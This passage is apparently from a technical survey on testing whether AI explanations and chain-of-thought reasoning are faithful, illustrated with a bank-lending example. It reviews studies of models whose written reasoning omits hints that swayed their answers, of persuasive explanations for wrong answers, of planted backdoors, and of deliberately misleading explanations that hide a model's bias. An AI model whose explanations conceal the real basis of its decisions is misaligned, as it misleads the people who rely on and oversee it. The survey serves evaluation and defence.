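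They used 100 problems for each kind of disturbance. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same partial solution undisturbed:

| Disturbance | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | −18.0 | −58 | −35 | −25 | −7 | +1 |
| Changed units | −8.6 | −33 | −7 | −20 | −8 | −2 |
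| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | −2.8 | −7 | −17 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | −4 | 0 | +1 |

Wrong arithmetic reduced accuracy the most, though it affected larger models much less. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the error through to its answer. Gemini 3 Flash corrected a similar mistake and called it a typo. With only 100 problems, a change of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

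The result for irrelevant additions is less reassuring than it looks because the text still contained the complete correct solution, so a model could copy the answer. In the thought injection tests, by contrast, the irrelevant text replaced useful reasoning. The losses from changed units may be overstated because some questions did not specify a unit. A model that gave the right length of time in seconds could be marked wrong because the expected answer was in minutes.

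Larger models did better here, but worse in the earlier test with short irrelevant thoughts. These findings are compatible because the tests require different things. Noticing that 42 + 14 is not 54 requires arithmetic, which larger models do better. With an irrelevant thought, the model has to abandon a line of reasoning that may contain no mistakes.

### What is known about closed models

Aravindan and Kejriwal could include closed models because they put the errors in the prompt. Injecting thoughts into a hidden trace is harder, because the companies that run the leading closed models do not let customers write in it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that those models would be the best at detecting edits, but could not test them because of this restriction.

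The researchers tested whether four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could detect edits to their reasoning traces. Half of the traces had been edited, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without a warning that their reasoning might have been changed, the models did no better than chance. With a warning, most results were only modestly above 50%, and many were not statistically different from guessing. The models detected changes in another model's trace about as well as in their own.

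The nearest test on a closed model is by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and then inserted reasoning in favour of the option the model normally rejected. For closed models, they had to put this reasoning in the visible response. Because the questions have no right answer, the test measures only whether a model returns to its usual choice.

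Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases. It detected the tampering with 67.6% accuracy, averaged over altered and unaltered responses. It never flagged an unaltered response, so it must have detected about 35% of the altered ones. In about 25% of cases it moved away from the inserted reasoning without identifying it as foreign, and in 11% it identified the reasoning as foreign but followed it anyway.

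Wang and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from 2026, whether it had written the earlier messages in a series of programming tasks. It nearly always answered no, even for most of the successful work it had done itself. A model's claim that someone tampered with its reasoning is therefore weak evidence unless the tester also knows how often the model makes the same claim about untouched reasoning.

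A bank that buys a closed model can still test the way an applicant might try to mislead the model. The bank can put misleading passages into the search results or documents that the model retrieves while it reasons, and count how many decisions change.

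## Corrupting written reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it

A tester can also edit a model's written reasoning to find out whether the model uses it. Suppose the bank's model writes that the applicant missed two payments, and then refuses the loan. The tester changes the sentence to say that the applicant never missed a payment, and runs the model again from there. If the model now approves the loan, its decision depended on that sentence. If it still refuses, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have detected the conflict with the application.

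In the thought injection studies, a model succeeded if it reached the right answer despite a planted error, but in a test of faithfulness the same result counts against the explanation, because the answer did not follow from the written reasoning.

### Four interventions from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised tests that later studies still build on. Their model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions after writing a chain of reasoning, usually three to six sentences long. They then interfered with the chain in four ways:

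- Truncating: they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is already settled after one sentence, the rest probably came too late to affect it.
- Adding a mistake: they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest again from there.
- Paraphrasing: a language model reworded the start of the chain, to test whether the wording carried information that a reader cannot see.
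- Filler: they replaced the chain with rows of dots, to test whether the model benefits only from the extra computing time.

The dots did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing made little difference to it, so neither test showed signs of hidden reasoning. Results from the other two tests varied widely by subject. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original chain remained, and used the area above the curve as a score, where 0 means the intervention never changed the answer.

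| Questions | Truncating | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On the easy science questions, the model could nearly always answer without the chain of reasoning, and the chain rarely changed its answer. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a model can depend on reasoning that does little to improve its accuracy. Larger models depended less on their reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they can solve more problems without it.

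One algebra question shows how multiple-choice options can distort the score. In an imaginary population, 30% own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the closest option when its result is not listed, but 7.2% was slightly closer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake.

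### Necessary and sufficient steps

A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees only that step. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, combine the two:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity here is the share of steps that are necessary, and sufficiency is the share that are sufficient. A score near 1 is supposed to indicate that the model uses its reasoning.

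Suppose an applicant earns 2,400 euros a month and spends 900 on rent and 1,100 on everything else. Asked how much he can save in a year, the model writes:

1. 2,400 − 900 = 1,500
2. 1,500 − 1,100 = 400
3. 400 × 12 = 4,800

One model given this chain might copy the last result in it, while another might ignore the chain and work out the answer again from the question, which is still in the prompt.

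| Steps shown | Model that copies | Model that recalculates |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 2 and 3 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 1 and 3 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 1 and 2 | 400 | 4,800 |
| Only 1 | 1,500 | 4,800 |
| Only 2 | 400 | 4,800 |
| Only 3 | 4,800 | 4,800 |

For the model that copies, one step in three is necessary and one in three is sufficient, so it scores 1/3 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.22. This is better than the score of the model that recalculates, 0 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though the copying model never does any arithmetic.

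The result also depends on whether the tester keeps the steps after the corrupted one or deletes them and lets the model continue, so scores from the two procedures are not comparable. If the tester changes the first result to 1,600 and keeps the later lines, the copier still answers 4,800. If the tester deletes those lines, a model that relies on the text will write 1,600 − 1,100 = 500 and answer 6,000.

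### Three reasons for an unchanged answer

A model may give the same answer despite a planted error in its reasoning because its answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, because other steps contain the same information, or because it corrected the error. Each possibility requires a further test.

| Reason | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative reasoning | Remove the whole chain, then try a coherent chain that leads to a different answer | The answer stays the same both times |
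| Redundant steps | Remove every step that gives the same information | The answer changes only when all of them are gone |
| Successful correction | Delete everything after the error and let the model continue | The model writes that the figure is wrong, or returns to the right one |

A model that rejects an error without writing a correction can produce the same results as one that ignores the written reasoning. Repeating the test on questions that the model gets wrong without written reasoning helps distinguish the two. If the model answers these questions correctly despite the error, it is probably using the undamaged parts of the chain.

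Reliability and faithfulness conflict only when the model corrects an error without writing the correction down. If the model writes "2,400 − 900 is 1,500, not 1,600" and carries on, the loan officer gets a correct decision and can see how the model reached it. If the model uses 1,500 while the text still shows 1,600, the decision may be right, but the calculation the officer reads did not produce it.

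Basu and Chakraborty propose training that rewards a model when deleting one of its reasoning steps changes its answer. This might produce more faithful reasoning, but it could also teach a model to fail whenever its reasoning contains a gap. They tried it only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and did not measure the step scores after training.

### Step tests on sixteen models

Basu and Chakraborty ran the step tests on 16 leading models, using film reviews, school maths problems and four other kinds of question, mostly with several hundred examples of each. The tests need no access to a model's weights and cost one or two dollars per model and task. These are some of the results, in percent:

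| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 88.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

They conclude that most of these models write reasoning that doesn't affect their answers, and that only models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini, use the steps they write.

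When o4-mini saw a review and one step of its own reasoning, it matched its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time. This is hard to believe, because a model guessing between positive and negative would match about half the time. Either o4-mini nearly always reversed its verdict, or the program that extracted its answers often found no usable one and counted that as a change. The second explanation is much more likely. A faulty extraction program had already misled the researchers on news topics, where Claude's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after they corrected it. Testers should count blank and unreadable responses separately before calculating any score.

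The conclusion about training is also weak. The two DeepSeek-R1 models in the study are smaller models trained on R1's output. GPT-OSS-120B did go through reinforcement learning, according to the model list in Young (2026), *Lie to Me*, yet it scored close to zero. Basu and Chakraborty classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking this training based on its behavior in their tests, so Grok-4 isn't independent evidence.

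The low scores are more credible, but they do not show that the model made no use of its reasoning. The full question stayed in the prompt during both step tests, so a capable model could answer it whatever the step contained. Steps can also repeat each other. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all pointed to a negative verdict, so deleting any one left four that still did.

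Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this redundancy, but their argument does not hold. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, necessity should be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to have a necessity of 0.1%. But necessity can be zero with only two independent routes, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

The same paper's experiment with made-up reviews suggests that redundancy affects how necessary each reasoning step is. When a review contained conflicting clues, such as bad acting and a beautiful story, instead of a single clue, necessity rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 3% to 35% for Claude. The bank should therefore run step tests on applications with reasons for and against approval, where each step is more likely to add something.

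They also describe a mode called scaffolding, in which writing out steps helps a model but the particular steps don't matter. Their main example is Kimi, which solved 96% of maths problems with written reasoning and 2% without. But without reasoning, Kimi also got only 3% of reviews right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and rewording the request did not help. Kimi's answers without reasoning were probably not in a form the scoring program could read, which would make the benefit of its reasoning look much larger than it was.

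Models that depended more on their steps were also more likely to agree with a wrong conclusion when the researchers attached it to the models' reasoning. The conflict between faithfulness and robustness would predict this correlation, but with 11 models it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### Where in the chain a mistake matters

Counting changed answers misses cases in which a model becomes less sure but does not switch. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the margin by which a model's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and calculated

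loss = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives a loss of 75. A negative loss means that the model became more confident. (They first divide both margins by a constant meant to make models comparable, but it cancels out of this ratio.)

The tests covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 100 examples each of bracket sequences, logic puzzles and school maths. On maths, the average loss exceeded 96 for both Llama and DeepSeek, so their answers depended heavily on the written reasoning. On the logic puzzles, Gemma answered 99% correctly, yet its average loss was −52.5, meaning that corrupting the reasoning made it more confident in the right answer.

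The loss peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and Ye and colleagues conclude that steps after this "reasoning horizon" contribute little or do harm. On maths, the peak came at step 5 of 6, so the evidence for a decline after it is a single step. Corrupting step 2 also removed the four steps after it, so the result combines the effects of the mistake and of the missing steps. Cutting the chain at the same point without adding a mistake would separate the two effects.

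### The answer at the end of the chain

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that this line distorts corruption tests, because a model can copy the answer from it without using the reasoning.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, complete solutions to school maths problems and corrupted one third of each solution at a time. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third lowered it from 97% to 21%. Most of this drop seems to have depended on the answer line rather than the final reasoning steps. When Garcia replaced only the answer line with a neutral sentence, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, and the largest loss, 6.3 points, came from corrupting the middle third.

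In another experiment he combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

The answer line clearly has the larger effect. Garcia reports that the reasoning changes accuracy by 1 to 5 points, but that holds only when the answer line is correct and accuracy has almost no room to rise. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and about 31 for the larger one.

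The effect also shrinks in larger models. Given correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line in 59% to 100% of cases, depending on the version of the test. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Garcia tested no models larger than that, so his results justify checking for this effect in the bank's model but don't show that it occurs there.

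The small models did use their reasoning while writing it. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after its first step and asked for the answer, the model was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the full chain. So a test on a finished chain can show a model ignoring steps it needed to reach the answer.

This could change some earlier scores considerably. In the example that Lanham and colleagues print, the chain ends with a sentence naming the correct option, and truncating removes that sentence first. Imagine a model that gives the same answer after zero, one, two or three sentences of a four-sentence chain, and then adopts whatever answer the fourth sentence states. Suppose its early answer matches the stated one half the time. The curve stays at 50% until the third sentence and then rises to 100%, which leaves an area above it of

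0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44

That equals the score for AQuA, the highest in the study, although the first three sentences had no effect. If the tester removed the answer sentence first and compared each answer with the one given after three sentences, the score would be 0. The answer sentence can't account for the entire real AQuA score, because reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But without a version of the test that omits the answer sentence, nobody can tell how much of the 0.44 reflects the reasoning.

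This criticism applies less to the scores for added mistakes, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the answer. Garcia describes one of his experiments as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but he left the later steps in place, so the experiment does not show that those scores were wrong.

Copying also can't explain the low scores in Basu and Chakraborty's study. Claude's maths solutions averaged 2.8 steps, so if it had only copied the answer from the last step, about 36% of the steps would have been necessary. The measured figure was 4.8%, so Claude probably solved the problems again.

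Garcia recommends three checks before interpreting a corruption test: measuring accuracy on the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the written reasoning, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end of that reasoning separately. The bank should also run every test with and without the sentence that gives the decision.

### Hint tests

A hint test changes the prompt, not the reasoning. The tester adds a suggestion, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and selects cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. The reasoning passes if it mentions the suggestion. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), showed that such suggestions can shift a model's answers considerably without ever being mentioned in the reasoning.

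In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a claim to have obtained the answer improperly. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had reported acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

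Those figures depend heavily on the method used to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared two methods on the same 10,276 cases. One searched for set phrases, passed the remaining cases to three language models, and found acknowledgement in 82.6%. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and found acknowledgement in 69.7%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

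The paper gives 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but its figures for each kind of hint average about 82%, so the 74.4% needs checking. In any case, a tester should publish the judge's instructions and have people read a sample of its verdicts.

Which text the tester reads also matters. Young found in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the visible answer. The search counted ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long trace is more likely than a short answer to contain by chance, so the true gap may be smaller. But a loan officer who sees only the final answer will still miss many acknowledgements of the hint. Even the trace may become less useful in future models, because training that rewards only correct answers does not directly reward readable reasoning.

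Reasoning that fails a hint test because it does not mention the hint can still affect the model's answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replaced such reasoning with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%. They call this reasoning incomplete, and their analysis suggests that a hint can work partly by changing what the model writes.

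They also asked each question many times and found that a model that omits a hint once may mention it on another attempt. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A 13% chance on each attempt would give about the same result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%), so a single explanation, which is all an applicant normally receives, could still omit the hint most of the time. More attempts barely helped when the hints were in the metadata.

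For the bank, an incomplete explanation can be as harmful as a false one. Suppose an applicant adds that his cousin, a bank director, recommends approval. The model approves the loan and writes only about his steady income. Replacing the reasoning with dots turns the approval into a refusal, and so does removing the cousin's recommendation from the application. The decision therefore depended on both, but a loan officer reading the explanation would not learn about the cousin's influence. To find such cases, the bank needs to run both tests on the same applications.

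## How misleading explanations affect the people who read them

A tester also has to find out how people respond to a misleading explanation. Suppose a bank's model wrongly recommends approving a loan, and the software between the model and the screen adds a calmly worded paragraph with two statistics and a reference. The loan officer may approve a loan she would have questioned if she had seen only the recommendation.

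In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan measured how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. They recruited 205 participants from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, and 30 were wrong and had persuasive ones.

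A language model wrote the explanations, which were two to five sentences long, following instructions that varied four things:

- Reasoning mode: seven options, including step-by-step reasoning, an analogy, and a "what if" comparison.
- Evidence type: citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or only a general reference to what the model has learned.
- Communication style: neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
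- Presentation format: plain text, or text with bullet points, bold type or emoji.

There were 126 combinations (7 × 3 × 3 × 2). Another model rated how trustworthy each explanation seemed, and the researchers removed the lowest-rated ones, so the results apply to explanations already screened for persuasiveness.

One question is what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answers that the epiglottis moves upward, compares it to a smart lid over the airway, and cites a well-known physiology textbook. The answer is wrong because the epiglottis covers the airway by folding down. A reader who vaguely remembers from school that the epiglottis acts as a lid would probably accept the answer.

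### How much trust the wrong answers kept

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. The trust miscalibration gap is the average rating for wrong answers minus the average rating for right ones:

ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

T is the rating that user u gives on question q, e_A is the explanation of the wrong answer with framing s, and e_B is the explanation of the right answer. The gap is the average rating for wrong answers minus the average for right answers, so it is well below zero if people can tell them apart. The trust-retention ratio divides the first average by the second, so a ratio of 100% means that people trusted wrong answers as much as right ones on average.

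Participants also chose a reason for each rating. The last row of the table combines the study's averages for each field, weighted by the number of ratings.

| Reason given for the rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 | 99% |
| Own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 | 78% |
| Trust in AI | 3.98 | 4.03 | +0.05 | 101% |
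| All ratings | 4.81 | 4.43 | −0.38 | 92% |

Fan and colleagues' main claim, that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, is based on the first row, which leaves out many of the people who noticed a mistake. For example, someone who knows how the epiglottis moves will tend to give her own knowledge as the reason for a low rating, so her rating is counted in the second row. Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers less. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but it is small, at 0.38 points on a seven-point scale.

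Participants gave the explanation as their reason for 65% of their ratings of wrong answers. They chose the same option whether they found the explanation convincing or unconvincing, so the figure doesn't show how often it persuaded them.

The retention ratio also makes the result look slightly worse than it is, because the scale starts at 1. If everybody had completely distrusted the wrong answers, the ratio would still have been 1/4.81, or about 21%. On a scale starting at 0, the overall ratio would be 3.43/3.81, or 90%.

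### The most persuasive framings

The most effective combination was step-by-step reasoning with citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. People trusted wrong answers framed this way almost a point more than right answers (a gap of +0.91). The second most effective combination, with a gap of +0.86, also used citations and a neutral tone. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations work best when they look like expert communication.

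There is fairly good evidence that citations raise trust, since they did so relative to the plain baseline in nearly every field. The evidence for a neutral tone is weaker because, although it did better than the other styles in several technical fields, it appears in six of the ten most persuasive combinations and six of the ten least persuasive.

The ranking is not very reliable. The survey used equations and proofs only for maths and logic questions, where it collected 826 ratings of wrong answers. The 42 combinations that include an equation or proof therefore received an average of at most about 20 ratings each. These combinations fill the bottom ten places in the ranking and five of the top ten, as one would expect if small samples were producing extreme averages. A tester with a limited budget should compare two or three framings with many ratings each.

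### Hard questions and unfamiliar subjects

| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.53 | 4.73 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |
| Maths and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.76 | 4.68 | −0.08 |
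| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |

People trusted wrong answers to easy questions much less than right ones, but trusted wrong answers to hard questions slightly more. Business and management, the field closest to lending, had the worst result. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations are most persuasive in fact-driven fields, where they can sound authoritative. That doesn't fit politics and history, which is also fact-driven but had the best result. Participants may have known more about that field.

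In some fields, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. This is odd, because people who don't know the answer should trust both equally. The persuasive framing might be responsible, and so might the questions. People who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting, and the right answer to a hard question can look surprising.

### Education, age and prior trust

Fan and colleagues report that less educated people, younger people and those who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. But people with a master's degree trusted wrong answers about as much as people whose education ended with high school (4.38 and 4.37). They trusted right answers more (4.97 against 4.63), which made the gap between their trust in wrong and right answers larger (−0.59 compared with −0.26). If these ratings carried over to lending, better-educated officers would reject fewer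 good recommendations but accept about as many bad ones.

Age shows a similar pattern. The gap was smaller for people aged 18 to 24 (−0.14) than for those aged 55 to 64 (−0.57), yet the older group trusted wrong answers more (4.75 against 4.49). The gap was largest for people over 65, but there were only five of them.

People who strongly trusted AI before the survey were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, with the largest gap between their ratings of the two of any trust group (−1.17). But they also rated wrong answers higher, at 4.61 on average, than people who strongly distrusted AI (3.65), who rated right answers no higher than wrong ones. A tester should therefore report the average ratings for both right and wrong answers, not only the gap.

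### Persuaded, or unable to check?

If people trust right and wrong answers equally, the explanations aren't necessarily the cause. People who know nothing about a subject and see only the AI's answers might rate their trust at 4.5 whether the answers are right or wrong, so there would be no gap even without explanations. Alternatively, they might rate wrong answers 3.0 without explanations and 4.5 with persuasive ones, in which case the explanations would have caused the misplaced trust. Fan and colleagues had no condition without explanations, so their results are consistent with both possibilities.

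The survey also made it hard to check facts. To keep people's attention, it warned anyone who left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. A participant who left to look up the epiglottis would have got a warning, whereas a bank officer can open the application and the credit record.

The ratings may not match what people would do, either. Fan and colleagues define trust as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but their published sample question is about trust in the explanation. Somebody can find the lid comparison reasonable and still choose another answer. Nobody in the study had to make a decision or bear its consequences, and the participants were not professionals in the fields they judged. The AI was also wrong three times out of four, a far higher error rate than a bank would accept. Average trust fell slightly over the 40 questions, by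 about 0.2 points.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people judged whether news headlines were true after an AI gave its verdict. False verdicts with explanations persuaded people more than false verdicts alone, and more than honest explanations did. A tendency to think analytically did not necessarily protect them. But people found a deceptive explanation less credible when its reasoning didn't support the verdict.

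In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, feel more confident in their own final answers and be less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

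Together these experiments make it likely that explanations contributed to the trust that Fan and colleagues measured, though they can't show how much. A bank could measure the effect on its own staff by giving officers past applications with known outcomes, randomly showing or hiding the explanation, and counting how many wrong recommendations they accept in each case.

### Law students and a biased bail model

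In an earlier experiment, an explanation misled people with legal knowledge because it left out what they needed to know. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on releasing defendants before trial. The students wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

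The model was a set of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could show some students the model itself. Others saw one of three simplified rule sets as an explanation. Each explanation agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of cases, so differences in their accuracy could not account for differences in trust. Then 41 students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender shown | Jail and missed court dates shown | Would trust the model |
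|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students (9.1% is one person in eleven), so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. But about one student in ten trusted the model when race and gender were visible, and roughly eight in ten did when they were not, a difference far too large to be chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

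This is better evidence of harm than the trust ratings in *When AI Persuades*, because every student judged the same model, and those who saw the model itself served as the comparison group. The participants also answered a question about deployment. However, they were students, and their answers had no effect on whether anyone went to jail.

The law students looked for race and gender, didn't find them, and drew a sensible conclusion from a misleading explanation. Training people to read explanations more critically would not have helped much, because they needed other information about the model, as an auditor does when the model's owner may be dishonest.

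Lakkaraju and Bastani tested a possible remedy. They let six other students ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six then trusted the model. Six people are very few, but the result is closer to the 9.1% than to the 88%. The remedy requires a tool that answers such questions accurately, which a bank that wants to hide discrimination would not offer.

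### Checking sources and deciding first

Sources did better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They increased reliance on right answers, although less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that citations make wrong answers more persuasive. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues' participants could click on the sources, while Fan and colleagues' could only read that a textbook existed. A reference that nobody opens mainly signals authority. The bank should therefore link each claim about an applicant to the document it came from, and record whether officers open it.

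Fan and colleagues propose, but have not tested, software that checks every number and citation in an explanation and labels those it cannot verify. In the epiglottis example, the cited book would pass a check that it exists, and the label "verified" might make the wrong answer more convincing. The software would have to check whether the book supports the claim that the epiglottis moves upward.

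Contradictions can also warn readers. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so something else about those three questions might explain the effect. An adversary would also remove any contradictions before showing anyone the text.

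Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people think a problem through for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI. The trust ratings suggest that this might work against a persuasive explanation when people have knowledge of their own to rely on. People who relied on their own knowledge rated their trust in wrong answers 1.29 points lower than in right ones, but they relied on it for only a fifth of the wrong answers. A loan officer who has read the bank statements can base a first decision on them. If she has only the model's summary, she has to guess, and she may abandon the guess as soon as she reads the explanation.

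## Deciding whether an explanation can be relied on in a high-stakes decision

How reliable an explanation must be depends on how people use it. An engineer misled by an explanation loses an afternoon, but a doctor who believes a false heat map may send a patient with cancer home. The use also affects who the likely adversary is and what evidence could replace the explanation.

### Finding errors in a model

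An engineer uses explanations as hints about where a model goes wrong. Often there is no adversary, although whoever supplied the training data may have planted a backdoor. She can test whether the explanations would reveal a fault by deliberately adding one to a copy of the model. With a skin cancer model, for example, she could add a small ruler to most of the malignant training images, retrain the copy, and confirm that adding a ruler to a new image changes its decision. The copy's explanations should then point to the ruler. If they usually don't, she can't treat harmless-looking explanations of the real model as a sign that it has no such fault.

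She can still use them to choose what to check, because she has to test each suspicion anyway. Rerunning the model without the suspicious feature gives better evidence, as does measuring its accuracy separately for each hospital, scanner and patient group.

### Helping a clinician accept or reject advice

Here the adversary may be a supplier who wants poor advice to look well founded, or someone who can alter images or training data. The ADV² attack produced wrong diagnoses of skin lesions with normal-looking heat maps, so a hospital can't judge an explanation by its appearance. It should test its clinicians on past cases, as suggested for loan officers, showing or hiding the explanation at random, and count how often they reject right advice and accept wrong advice.

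Explanations can reduce total errors even when they lead clinicians to accept more of a model's wrong recommendations. Suppose the model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, clinicians accept 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations and reject 100 of the 900 right ones, which makes 140 errors. With explanations, they accept 60 wrong recommendations and reject 60 right ones, which makes 120. The total falls because clinicians follow the model more often and the model is usually right. If an attack made the model wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and clinicians accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, the explanations would raise the total from about 198 errors to 227.

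The hospital should therefore not use explanations that make clinicians accept more wrong advice, even if total errors fall. The model's accuracy on similar patients, a second reader or a biopsy would better help a clinician decide whether to follow the model.

### Giving a refused applicant reasons

The main risk for a refused applicant is that the lender may prefer not to state the real reason. To test the explanation, the lender should rerun the deployed model on the same application with the cited problem corrected, for example with two missed payments removed. The explanation fails if the score hardly changes, or changes no more than it does when the lender alters a detail it did not cite.

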